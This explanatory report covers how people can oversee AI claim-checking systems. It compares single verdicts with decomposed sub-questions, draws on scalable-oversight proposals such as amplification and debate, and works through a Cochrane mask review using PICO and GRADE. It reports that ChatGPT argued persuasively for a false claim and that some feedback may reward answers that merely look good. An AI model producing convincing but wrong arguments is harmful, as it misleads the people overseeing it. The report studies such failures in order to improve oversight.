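# Structured question decomposition for human oversight of AI claim checking

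## Ways for a person to oversee an AI that checks claims

An AI claim checker takes a factual claim, looks for evidence for and against it, and judges whether the claim holds. Social media platforms run such systems on posts, and AI developers use them on the output of other AI models. Often a person, the overseer, makes the final decision to accept, correct or reject the checker's output. How well they can do this may depend on how the checker lays out its work. One possible layout comes from evidence synthesis, the discipline behind systematic reviews in medicine. It has a template for stating a question in parts (PICO) and a method for rating how certain the answer is (GRADE). Whether dividing a claim similarly helps people catch an AI's mistakes is an open question.

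### How a claim checker works

Most current checkers combine a large language model with a web search engine. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, distinguish two designs. In a pipeline, the developers fix the order of steps in advance: analyse the claim, retrieve evidence, assess it, and predict a verdict. In an agent, the model chooses each action as it goes, which may be to search again, visit a page, or stop. Their own checker is an agent limited to 30 searches and page visits per claim. It gives each claim one of four labels: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough information. The last label means that the search found too little evidence to decide either way.

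Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe a checker at Google DeepMind that works in five steps. It splits a sentence into its separate factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, writes out reasoning, and rates each claim and then the whole sentence. The developers run it 50 times on the same sentence and take the most common rating. The share of valid runs that agree with that rating serves as the model's confidence. (Fifty runs can agree because they all lean on the same weak source, so model confidence is a different thing from certainty of evidence.)

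AI systems that check claims often already use decomposition. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) turns the habits of human fact-checkers into written instructions for AI agents, including breaking a complex claim into sub-questions, a mandatory search for counter-evidence, and rules for when to stop looking. Showing the overseer the sub-questions is a separate design choice.

The first reason to have a person oversee an AI checker is its error rate. Across six benchmarks, Wang and colleagues' checker was right on 70.39% of claims on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search on 64.97%. Those benchmarks are hard, and newer models may well do better. Still, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several AI models gave its staff misinformation about false claims then circulating online, both before and after Full Fact had written about them.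 By contrast, Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, describes leaving an agent to check 82 photographs overnight and judges the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". If that is right, oversight is needed less often but is also harder, because few people could redo the work to check it.

The verdicts have consequences. On X, AI systems now draft many of the Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under posts. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a report that eight bots write half of them. DiResta (2026) explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that a note appears only once enough human raters with differing perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate. The risk is less visible in AI development. Jain and colleagues note that when people can no longer judge a model's answers reliably, their feedback may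 reward answers that merely look good.

### One claim in two formats

Suppose someone posts on a town's forum: "The pool shortened its hours because fewer people were swimming." A checker finds the pool's timetable, with shorter hours from January 2025, and the council's annual report, which records a 12% fall in visits during 2025. It concludes that the claim is true, but the evidence doesn't show this. The recorded fall came after the change, so the shorter hours may have caused it.

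In the first format, the end-to-end verdict, the overseer sees a single label for the whole claim, "true", with or without an explanation such as "The council cut the pool's hours in January 2025, and visits fell by 12%." The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) returns this kind of output: a verdict, a confidence score, reasoning, a rating of the source level and, sometimes, references. The overseer has one decision to make. The screen may show everything needed to spot the mistake, but nothing directs the overseer's attention to the dates.

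In the second format, the decomposed check, the overseer sees something like this:

1. Did the pool shorten its hours? Yes (timetable, January 2025).
2. Were fewer people swimming there before the change? Yes (annual report for 2025).
3. Did the council shorten the hours for that reason? Yes (no evidence beyond the two answers above).

The overseer judges each answer against its own evidence and then puts the answers back together, a step called recombination. This claim holds only if all three answers hold. The date beside the second answer is enough to reject it, and the third has no support, so the overseer changes the verdict to "not enough information".

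The example makes decomposition look better than it is, because the second sub-question happens to include the words "before the change". If the checker had asked only "Did visits fall?", the correct answer would have been yes, and a careful overseer could have approved it. Decomposition moves some of the original claim's difficulty into choosing the sub-questions and some into recombining the answers, where small errors can compound. Making three judgements also takes longer than making one. Designs divide the work differently. The AI may answer every sub-question for the person to review, the person may answer first and then see the AI's version, or the AI may pass on only the parts it is unsure of.

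### Where the idea came from

Question decomposition rests on the hope that small questions are easier to judge than large ones. The idea entered AI research through a broader concern about how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also mean handling a large number of cases.

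Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose iterated amplification for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which no single person can perform or even judge well. A person faced with a question writes a sub-question that would help, gets an answer from a copy of the AI, repeats this a fixed number of times, and then composes an answer to the original question. The AI trains on the answers that the person and the copies produce together until it can give similar answers alone. The person then repeats the process with the improved AI. In their example, a person compares two designs for a public transit system by asking which is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The question of cost divides into construction, maintenance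 and disruption, which can be divided again. The person decides how to weigh the answers, which usually requires value judgements as well as facts.

All of this assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the AI does better than one copy working alone. Christiano and colleagues argue for this by analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals, but they did not test it on people. Their experiments used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human, on puzzles with a known way of dividing them. They say these experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They also use decomposition to produce training data, where it can be very inefficient as long as it helps at all, but an overseer with three minutes per claim needs a decomposition that fits within that time.

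The general idea takes its name from *Factored Cognition*, a project by Ought, a research organisation that worked on machine-assisted deliberation. The project begins with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a hard question and can delegate to up to 100 fast copies of yourself, each of whom can delegate to 100 more. The question is how much such a tree of small, mostly independent tasks could accomplish if no one in it saw the whole problem. Ought's *Factored Cognition* tutorial also distinguishes between supervising the steps of a system's reasoning and supervising only its final results, which closely matches the difference between the two formats.

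A related proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), has two AI systems argue before a human judge. Their disagreement narrows as they argue. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a person judging a large piece of software ends up needing to understand only one specific claim about one part of it.

Proponents have raised most of the serious doubts themselves. *AI safety via debate* concedes that many judgements require adding up different lines of evidence, whereas a debate zooms in on one consideration, and that some arguments may turn on concepts the judge cannot understand. Then there is the problem of obfuscated arguments. A large claim can break into many sub-claims of which only one is false, and, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the difficulty, neither debater may know which one. A human reading down such a list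 would find every line plausible. (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a changed set of rules meant to reduce the problem.)

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states that decomposition is useful if the hard sub-tasks are easier to evaluate than the original. Some sub-tasks will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. The pool's third sub-question has this problem to a small degree, because a council's reasons are harder to establish than its timetable. A person who treats related answers as independent will also be overconfident. Industrial practice does not settle whether decomposition is useful, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

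### Counting the errors that people catch

An overseer can make two kinds of mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe what people do, which can differ from what they feel. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option.

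Counting final answers alone leaves something out. If the AI calls a false claim true and the overseer agrees, the AI may have talked the overseer out of a correct view, or the overseer may have held the wrong view all along. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for an answer before the person sees the AI's, and for a second answer afterwards. Where the first answer and the AI's differ, and there are only two possible labels, four outcomes remain:

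| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Person's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls them relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) and relative positive self-reliance (RSR):

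RAIR = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

RSR = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Suppose an overseer starts out wrong on 20 claims that the AI has right, and switches to the AI's answer on 12. Their RAIR is 12/20, or 0.6. If the same person starts out right on 10 claims that the AI has wrong, and keeps their answer on 7, their RSR is 7/10, or 0.7. Both ratios run from 0 to 1. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) interpret a low RAIR as a sign of under-reliance and a low RSR as a sign of over-reliance.

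RSR uses a narrow definition of over-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares it with a broader one. The two differ when the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer are all wrong. The broad definition counts this case as over-reliance, while the narrow one excludes it because the AI didn't change the person's mind. The broad definition is more useful for oversight, since an uncaught error does the same damage whoever made it first.

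The narrow ratios also miss a case that decomposition is supposed to produce, in which the person and the AI are both wrong at first but the final answer is right. For example, someone reads the post about the pool, thinks "probably true", then sees the date beside the second sub-question and changes their mind. Schemmer and colleagues class this as collaboration and exclude it from their measure.

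A plainer pair of numbers does register it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write q1 for human accuracy on the items the AI gets right and q0 for human accuracy on the items it gets wrong. The link to RSR is easy to write down. Let h be the share of the AI's errors on which the person's first answer was right, and c the share of the remaining errors on which the person ends up right anyway. Then

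q0 = h · RSR + (1 − h) · c

A format can raise q0 by making people firmer (RSR), by improving their first judgement (h), or by showing them something neither they nor the AI had noticed (c). RSR measures only the first effect.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Let a be the AI's accuracy. A share a of all claims are ones the AI gets right, and on these the overseer is right with frequency q1. On the remaining share, 1 − a, the overseer is right with frequency q0. Adding the two groups gives

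overall accuracy = a · q1 + (1 − a) · q0

Take an AI that is right 90% of the time, and a new display that raises q1 by 2 points and lowers q0 by 15. The change in overall accuracy is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 15 = 0.3 points, a small gain. With illustrative starting values of 90% for q1 and 50% for q0, a batch of 1,000 claims looks like this:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer right, of 900 claims the AI has right | 810 | 828 |
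| Overseer right, of 100 claims the AI has wrong | 50 | 35 |
| Overseer right, of all 1,000 | 860 | 863 |

The new display scores better on the usual headline measure, but 65 of the AI's 100 errors get through with it, compared with 50 with the old display.

As the AI becomes more accurate, overall accuracy becomes a worse measure of how well the overseer catches its errors. Let a be the share of claims the AI gets right, and let q1 and q0 be the overseer's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong. A one-point gain in q1 cancels a loss of a/(1 − a) points in q0, which is 1.5 points when the AI is right 60% of the time, 9 points at 90% and 99 points at 99%. At 99%, an overseer could stop catching errors almost entirely with little effect on overall accuracy.

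An overseer who approves everything has a q1 of 100% and a q0 of zero, and so scores a. In the example that is 900 out of 1,000, better than either display. To beat the AI, the person must catch more errors than they introduce by overturning correct verdicts, which means (1 − a) · q0 > a · (1 − q1). Schemmer and colleagues include a similar test in their definition of appropriate reliance, which requires the person with AI advice to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. A fair comparison of formats needs both q1 and q0, because with two labels, an overseer who always contradicts the AI catches every error but also overturns every correct verdict.

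An experiment also needs enough AI errors to measure how people respond to them. An AI that is right 90% of the time will make about one mistake in ten claims, which is too few to assess any one participant reliably, so experimenters often add more. Schemmer and colleagues showed people as many wrong AI answers as right ones, although their AI was about 86% accurate. The overall accuracy from such a design is a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use. Anyone who has q1 and q0 can use the formula to recompute it for a more realistic a, but this assumes people stay as alert when errors are rare as when half the answers are wrong.

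## How evidence synthesis divides a question and grades the answer: one health claim worked through

In early 2023 many commentators claimed that a new medical review had shown that "masks don't work". The review came from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care. A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on a question by a method fixed in advance. *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues, 2023) covered 78 randomised trials of masks, hand-washing and similar measures. It soon reached policymakers. The Florida Department of Health's *Public Health Integrity Committee Meeting Notebook* (2023) reprints the review for a March meeting that had masks for school-aged children on its agenda.

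That same month Karla Soares-Weiser, editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, called the claim "an inaccurate and misleading interpretation" in Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023). She wrote that the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. An AI checker could give the commentators' claim a single label, but taking it through the steps of a systematic review gives a longer answer.

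### Stating the question

Reviewers begin by writing the question in four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). In the mask review, the population is the general public, the intervention is medical or surgical masks, the comparison is no masks, and the main outcomes are respiratory illness and side effects.

The word "masks" leaves the intervention ambiguous, because a trial can give people masks without getting them to wear any. In the Bangladeshi village trial that contributed most to the review's mask results, staff handed out free masks and promoted them in markets and mosques. Observers then found 42.3% of people wearing masks in villages with the campaign, compared with 13.3% in villages without it. In a Danish trial, researchers posted 50 masks to each participant, and 46% reported following the instructions fully. Among pilgrims at the Hajj in Mecca, 24.7%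 of those given masks wore them daily, compared with 14.3% of the others.

As a rough illustration, suppose that wearing a mask halves the wearer's risk and does nothing for anyone else. With the Bangladeshi rates of mask-wearing, average risk falls to 1 − 0.423 × 0.5 = 0.79 of its original level in the villages with the campaign, and to 1 − 0.133 × 0.5 = 0.93 in those without it. The ratio of the two is about 0.84, so a trial of the campaign would find a reduction of about 16%, although each wearer's risk had fallen by 50%. If masks cut the wearer's risk by 20%, the campaign would appear to cut illness by only 6%, which is hard to distinguish from no effect.

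A health ministry deciding whether to pay for a mask campaign needs to know the campaign's effect, given that many people will ignore it, while a passenger deciding whether to put on a mask needs to know the effect of wearing one. The trials mostly measure the effect of a campaign, but "masks don't work" sounds like a claim about the effect of wearing a mask.

### Dividing it by outcome

Reviewers then take each outcome separately. Jefferson and colleagues chose two main outcomes, cases of respiratory illness and side effects of the intervention, and five secondary ones: deaths, severity of illness, absence from work or school, hospital admissions and complications. They also separated illness identified by symptoms from laboratory-confirmed infections. Symptom reports are easier to collect but less reliable, since people who know they are in the mask group may report a sore throat differently.

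Dividing the question this way shows where evidence is missing. The trials comparing masks with no masks reported nothing on deaths, hospital admissions, absenteeism or complications. Someone who hears that masks "don't work" might reasonably think that they don't prevent deaths, but these trials had no data on that.

### Finding and screening the studies

Reviewers set the rules for including a study before they search, so that they can't pick studies by their results. Jefferson and colleagues accepted only trials that randomly assigned people or groups to wear masks. Earlier versions of the review had also included observational studies, in which people decide for themselves whether to wear one. People who choose to wear masks probably take other precautions too, and the effects are hard to separate.

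For the 2023 update, the team searched four databases and two trial registers, then followed citations to and from the new studies. After removing duplicates, they had 2,936 records. Software discarded records that were obviously not randomised trials, and people read the remaining titles and abstracts. The team then retrieved 35 full papers and included 11 new trials. Five of the reviewers applied the inclusion rules independently, and an arbiter settled disagreements. Of the 78 trials now in the review, 12 compared surgical masks with no masks.

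Other reviewers chose different rules. *Effectiveness of face masks for reducing transmission of SARS-CoV-2* describes a review that included observational studies and found low-to-moderate strength evidence that masks protect against COVID-19 in the community. *Face masks to prevent transmission of respiratory infections* pools 18 randomised trials and is also more favourable to masks, partly because it uses estimates adjusted for differences between participants. Fixing the rules in advance lets a reader see where two reviews differ, though the rules may still be wrong. An overseer cannot make that comparison if an AI checker returns only a verdict and three links.

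### Judging each trial's risk of bias

Reviewers use "risk of bias" to mean the risk that flaws in a trial push its result in one direction. Cochrane's *RoB 2* page recommends the RoB 2 tool for randomised trials in Cochrane reviews. *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) divides the judgement into five domains. In each, the assessor answers fairly factual "signalling questions" with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. An algorithm uses the answers to propose a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk for that domain, which the assessor can override with a stated reason. The overall judgement generally follows the worst domain, but several domains with some concerns can add up to high risk.

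Jefferson and colleagues used Cochrane's older tool, with the ratings low, high and unclear. What they recorded about the Bangladeshi trial can still illustrate the five domains:

| RoB 2 domain | A typical question | What the reviewers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Was the allocation random? | Whole villages went into one group, so recruiters could not steer individuals |
| Departures from the intended intervention | Did participants or staff know who was in which group? | The staff promoting masks knew |
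| Missing data | Are there results for nearly everyone? | Laboratory results for only 40% of people with symptoms |
| Measurement of the outcome | Could knowing the group have influenced the measurement? | Yes, for outcomes that depended on people's own reports |
| Selection of the reported result | Did the researchers choose among several analyses? | A planned blood-test outcome went unreported |

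The last entry counted against the trial under the older tool. It would not count in the same way under RoB 2, because assessors judge the results that researchers did report, one at a time. A single trial can therefore be at low risk of bias for one outcome and high risk for another. Sterne and colleagues explain that some problems, such as a subjective measurement, affect only certain outcomes.

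Reviewers using RoB 2 must also choose between the ministry's question, about the effect of being assigned to an intervention, and the passenger's, about the effect of adhering to it. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, tell assessors who want the effect of assignment not to penalise a trial for non-adherence that would also occur outside it. Assessors who want the effect of adhering must ask whether non-adherence was common enough to affect the outcome. In the Bangladeshi trial, where 42.3% of people wore masks, it probably was. Simply comparing the two groups of villages would then be an inappropriate way to estimate the effect of adhering.

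Comparing only the people who wore masks with those who didn't would bring back the differences that randomisation was meant to remove. Statistical methods can estimate the effect of adherence, but they require strong assumptions, and Sterne and colleagues expect most reviews to estimate the effect of assignment instead.

The signalling questions resemble the sub-questions of a decomposed check, with the algorithm handling recombination. Their purpose is partly to make assessors more consistent, since studies of the older tool had found only moderate reliability. (How well AI models fill in the form is a matter for the later section on automated reviews.)

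### Pooling the results

Where trials are similar enough, reviewers combine them into a weighted average. The usual measure is the risk ratio, the risk in the mask group divided by the risk in the comparison group, so that 1 means no difference and 0.95 means 5% fewer cases. Jefferson and colleagues used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between trials. If trial i has a log risk ratio y with standard error s, and τ² is the variance between trials, then

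weight of trial i = 1 ÷ (s² + τ²)

pooled log risk ratio = sum of (weight × y) ÷ sum of weights

Precise trials count for more, but when τ² is large the weights become more equal. The team left out of the pool two trials among health workers, one of which had a confidence interval from 0.02 to 32. They also dropped a trial that had randomised just three clusters of people to three groups. The results for surgical masks against no masks were these:

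| Outcome | Cases per 1,000 without masks | Cases per 1,000 with masks (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu-like or COVID-like illness | 160 | 152 (134 to 174) | 0.95 (0.84 to 1.09) | 9 | Moderate |
| Laboratory-confirmed flu or COVID-19 | 40 | 40 (29 to 57) | 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) | 6 | Moderate |
| Side effects | – | – | – | 3 | Very low |

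The figures per 1,000 are a typical risk multiplied by the risk ratio (160 × 0.95 = 152). The intervals matter more here than the central estimates. For flu-like illness, the data fit anything from 26 fewer cases per 1,000 people to 14 more. If people in every trial had worn masks at Bangladeshi rates, even a mask that halved the wearer's risk would have produced an effect at the edge of that interval. Only two of these trials took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and many of the others ran when fewer respiratory viruses were circulating.

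### Grading the certainty

The last column of the table comes from GRADE, which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies traditionally starts at low. Reviewers then look for five reasons to rate it down, by one level or more each:

- **Risk of bias.** The reviewers took a level off the result for flu-like illness because people knew whether they had masks.
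- **Inconsistency**, when trials disagree by more than chance would explain. This cost a level in a separate comparison of N95 respirators, which filter more finely, with surgical masks.
- **Indirectness**, when the studies tested a different population, intervention, comparison or outcome from the one in the question.
- **Imprecision**, when the interval is too wide. The result for laboratory-confirmed infection lost a level for this.
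- **Publication bias**, when studies with unwelcome results may have stayed out of print. The team planned to look for signs of it only in pools of more than ten studies, and the mask pools had nine and six.

The evidence on side effects lost one level for lack of blinding and two for imprecision, which took it from high to very low.

Reviewers can also rate evidence up, mainly when it comes from observational studies, for three reasons: a very large effect, a dose-response pattern, and remaining biases that would have worked against the effect found. These reasons matter where a trial would be impossible or unethical. Nobody could assign people to smoke for thirty years, but smokers get lung cancer many times more often than non-smokers, and their risk rises with how much they smoke. None of these reasons affected the ratings of the mask results.

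Over two decades, GRADE guidance spread across many separate papers. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) describes this guidance as out of date and poorly organised. Core GRADE, a series of seven articles in the BMJ, sets out the essentials for people who write reviews and guidelines. It keeps the four levels and the five reasons for rating down but shortens the instructions, which begin in *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) with how to phrase the PICO question.

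In *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), reviewers also choose whether to rate their certainty that there is any effect at all or their certainty that the effect is large enough to matter to patients. A confidence interval that crosses the chosen threshold is a reason to rate down for imprecision.

This could change the grade for masks. Suppose people would consider ten fewer illnesses per 1,000 worth the trouble of a mask. The interval for flu-like illness includes 26 fewer, so the data can't rule out a worthwhile benefit, and the certainty of "little or no difference" should drop a second level, to low. If people cared only about reductions of 30 or more, it could stay at moderate. Similarly, a reviewer who wanted to know the effect of wearing a mask would have good reason to take off another level for indirectness, because the trials tested something else.

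The grade has practical consequences. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty.

### What a single label would discard

Laid out as a decomposed check, the review's answer looks something like this:

1. Did giving out and promoting masks reduce flu-like illness? Probably little or no difference (moderate certainty).
2. Did it reduce laboratory-confirmed infection? Probably little or no difference (moderate certainty).
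3. Does wearing a mask protect the wearer? These trials can't settle it.
4. Do masks reduce deaths? No data.
5. Do masks have side effects? Some people report discomfort and trouble breathing, but nobody measured this well (very low certainty).

If an end-to-end checker labelled the commentators' claim "false", the label would match the view of Cochrane's editor-in-chief, but a reader who saw it beside "masks don't work" could easily conclude that the review had shown that masks do work. The label "true" also has some support, since the review's abstract states that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference". "Not enough information" fits the third and fourth answers but leaves out the first two. It would also leave out the review's moderate-certainty finding that hand-washing programmes cut acute respiratory illness by about 14%.

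GRADE has no rule for merging the five answers into one, and reviewers rate only the individual outcomes. Deciding whether a possible eight fewer illnesses per 1,000 is worth the discomfort requires a judgement about values, which a guideline panel makes separately and openly.

The structure does not reliably protect people from error. All of it was in print when the commentators got the review wrong. Jefferson and colleagues were also inconsistent. Their abstract uses "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low, but their plain language summary uses "may" for the finding on flu-like illness, which the abstract rates as moderate certainty. In the summary's first key message, they say they are "uncertain" whether wearing masks helps.

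Soares-Weiser apologised for that last wording, and Cochrane asked for changes to the summary and abstract. In June 2024 Cochrane announced that it was no longer seeking them because it had decided they would not affect the review's scientific integrity. Soares-Weiser's own word, "inconclusive", is also hard to reconcile with two ratings of moderate certainty. Experts who had the full breakdown could still disagree about how to combine its parts into an overall answer.

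### Doctors checking claims from Reddit

Unlike the mask claim, most health claims online have no review to check them against. *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes end-to-end fact-checking the wrong goal in medicine, drawing on a small study of clinical experts.

The researchers took claims from Reddit forums for people with particular conditions. For each claim, five experts saw the full post, a description of the claim's population, intervention and outcome, and the abstracts of ten randomised trials that software had retrieved. The researchers left out the comparison because people rarely state one, and gave "Vitamin C cured my flu" as an example. The experts rated how relevant each abstract was to the population, intervention and outcome, and whether it supported the claim. They then sorted the abstracts into tiers by relevance and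 quality, chose one of six labels for the claim based on the evidence alone, and wrote an explanation. They could add a second label based on their own clinical knowledge. Each expert did this for 20 claims over three rounds, with discussions and changes to the instructions between rounds.

Agreement was poor even in the last round of five claims. The researchers measured it with κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. κ was 0.71 on whether a trial's intervention was relevant to the claim, 0.42 for its population and 0.20 for its outcome. It was 0.12 on the final label and below zero on the label from clinical knowledge.

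The κ of 0.12 makes the experts look more divided than they were. They chose "no relevant abstracts" in 20 of their 25 final judgements, and did so unanimously on three of the five claims, so at least 68% of the possible pairs of judgements matched. But when one label is that common, chance alone would produce at least 64% agreement, which keeps κ low. It matters more that the experts mostly couldn't use the evidence, even though the researchers had tried to remove claims that no trial could test.

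Joseph and colleagues give three reasons why the task is so hard. The first is that claims in the wild don't match trials. One person with epilepsy asked whether grapefruit interferes with two particular seizure drugs, and no trial has tested that combination. Some claims involve no intervention, some would require an unethical trial, and others would need a trial that is impractical or of little use to medicine. (The software may also have missed relevant trials, since the researchers didn't test how well it searched.)

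The second reason is that claims are underspecified. Someone with ADHD wrote that herbs are proven to help with "regulating the cycle". The experts couldn't tell whether this meant easing menstrual symptoms or skipping periods. They also thought the post falsely assumed that the menstrual cycle affects how well ADHD medication works, and they disagreed about whether the label should reflect that. Joseph and colleagues point out that existing methods of splitting up claims don't catch unstated premises.

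Third, experts who read a claim the same way can still label it differently. If pineapple juice eases blocked sinuses but not within days, one doctor may call the claim that it is a quick remedy slightly inaccurate, while another may call it false and harmful.

A claim from an earlier round shows why the missing comparison matters. A patient with lupus wrote that a doctor wanted to use prednisone, a steroid, to reduce kidney inflammation. From the same ten abstracts, different experts concluded that the evidence supported the claim, partially supported it, partially refuted it, or was irrelevant. The expert who found it irrelevant had noticed that every group in every trial received prednisone, so the trials could show only what a second drug added. Others had judged the combination of drugs. Including the sub-question "prednisone compared with what?" would have made this clear before anyone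 chose a label.

Joseph and colleagues propose that a checker should behave more like a doctor talking with a patient. It would ask what the person means, steer them towards a related question that has evidence, and decline to answer if there isn't one. They observe that experts who chose different labels often accepted each other's explanations. This is a good argument against relying on labels, but the study doesn't show that their alternative works, because they didn't build or test it. They also didn't compare experts who had the claim in parts with experts who had it whole. The agreement figures do suggest that breaking a claim into parts can show where experts disagree. The experts largely agreed about which treatment a trial had tested, but much less about whether its outcome was the one the patient cared about.

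### Claims that are not about treatments

One of the four reasons that made claims untestable, "no intervention", applies to most of the claims that general fact-checkers assess. How much of the procedure they can still use depends on the kind of claim.

Many political claims are about the effect of an intervention. "The new bus lane cut journey times" fits PICO well: people travelling on that road, the bus lane, the same road without it, and minutes per journey. Writing down the comparison is again the useful part, because "the same road last year" and "similar roads without a bus lane" could give different answers. Randomised trials will be rare, so under GRADE the evidence would start at low certainty and rarely be rated higher.

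The claim that the swimming pool shortened its hours "because fewer people were swimming" is harder to grade. It concerns why one council made one decision, so there is no population to sample and no set of studies to average. GRADE's reasons for doubting evidence still work as a checklist. The council's annual report was indirect evidence because it covered the wrong period, and an overseer who had to rate directness for each sub-question would have had to look at the dates. The council's account of its own motives would raise a concern much like risk of bias.

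The starting levels make no sense for a plain historical fact, such as whether a minister had read a safety report before a vote. A single signed and dated copy could settle the matter, while twenty newspaper articles that repeat one agency's story amount to one source. Pooling the articles would make the answer look more certain without adding evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on who recorded the event, how they knew, whether they had a reason to mislead, and whether the sources are independent. Historians and journalists routinely ask these questions, but RoB 2's algorithms, written for randomised trials, don't cover them.

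Even the mask claim has a part of this kind, because whether a Cochrane review "showed" something is a question about a document. To answer it, a checker must read the review and decide what "showed" requires. A checker for general claims could borrow the methods of splitting the question, setting the search rules before searching and giving a reason for each doubt, but its developers would have to write their own rules for what makes an answer "moderate" or "low".

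## Verdicts with explanations and confidence scores: what readers do with them

Most AI checkers give people an end-to-end verdict, usually with a paragraph of explanation and sometimes a confidence score. Since 2023, researchers have tested this format on more than 3,000 people, whose performance is the baseline that decomposition has to improve on.

### ChatGPT's verdicts on news headlines

The largest experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is long obsolete. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, participants saw the headlines alone, with fact-checks by people, with fact-checks by ChatGPT, or with a button that revealed ChatGPT's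 fact-check. The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones.

ChatGPT's checks didn't improve discernment, which was 4.5 points lower among people who always saw them than among people who saw none (95% interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 higher). Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. Much of the gap between the two kinds of checks probably reflects accuracy. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It labelled 4 of the true headlines false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts the model's accuracy at 52% when "unsure" counts as wrong.

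Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in the two false headlines that it rated "unsure" rose by 9.12 points, and readers may have taken that rating as mild support. Two headlines are too few to establish a general rule, but a checker that uses the label "not enough information" might also raise belief in false claims.

A later experiment, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), gave people a live chatbot and headlines less than six months old. Wrong verdicts again swayed what people believed, but this time the chatbot improved discernment. The paper suggests three reasons for the difference: in the earlier experiment, the model was not set up for fact-checking and could not search the web, the headlines varied widely in age, and participants saw screenshots instead of a chatbot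 they could question.

### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, separated the claims that the AI got right from those it got wrong. Their 80 participants were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each judged 20 claims from a collection that other people had written, using Wikipedia, to be as deceptive as possible. ChatGPT was right on 78% of them. The researchers split the participants into five groups of 16:

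| What people saw | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | – | 73% | 56% | – |
| Explanation and passages | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

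People who read the explanation were about as accurate overall as people who read the passages, and they took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who saw only the claim. They were also less accurate overall than ChatGPT alone. Out of 100 claims, they would have corrected about 8 of ChatGPT's 22 errors and overturned about 10 of its 78 correct verdicts.

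Showing arguments for both sides made people less likely to accept ChatGPT's errors, but also less accurate on claims it had judged correctly. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a false claim. When asked to defend the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, it wrote that he did, although he ranks fifth. Accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong was 43% when people saw the passages with the explanation and 35% when they saw the explanation alone, but with 16 people in each group this difference could easily be chance.

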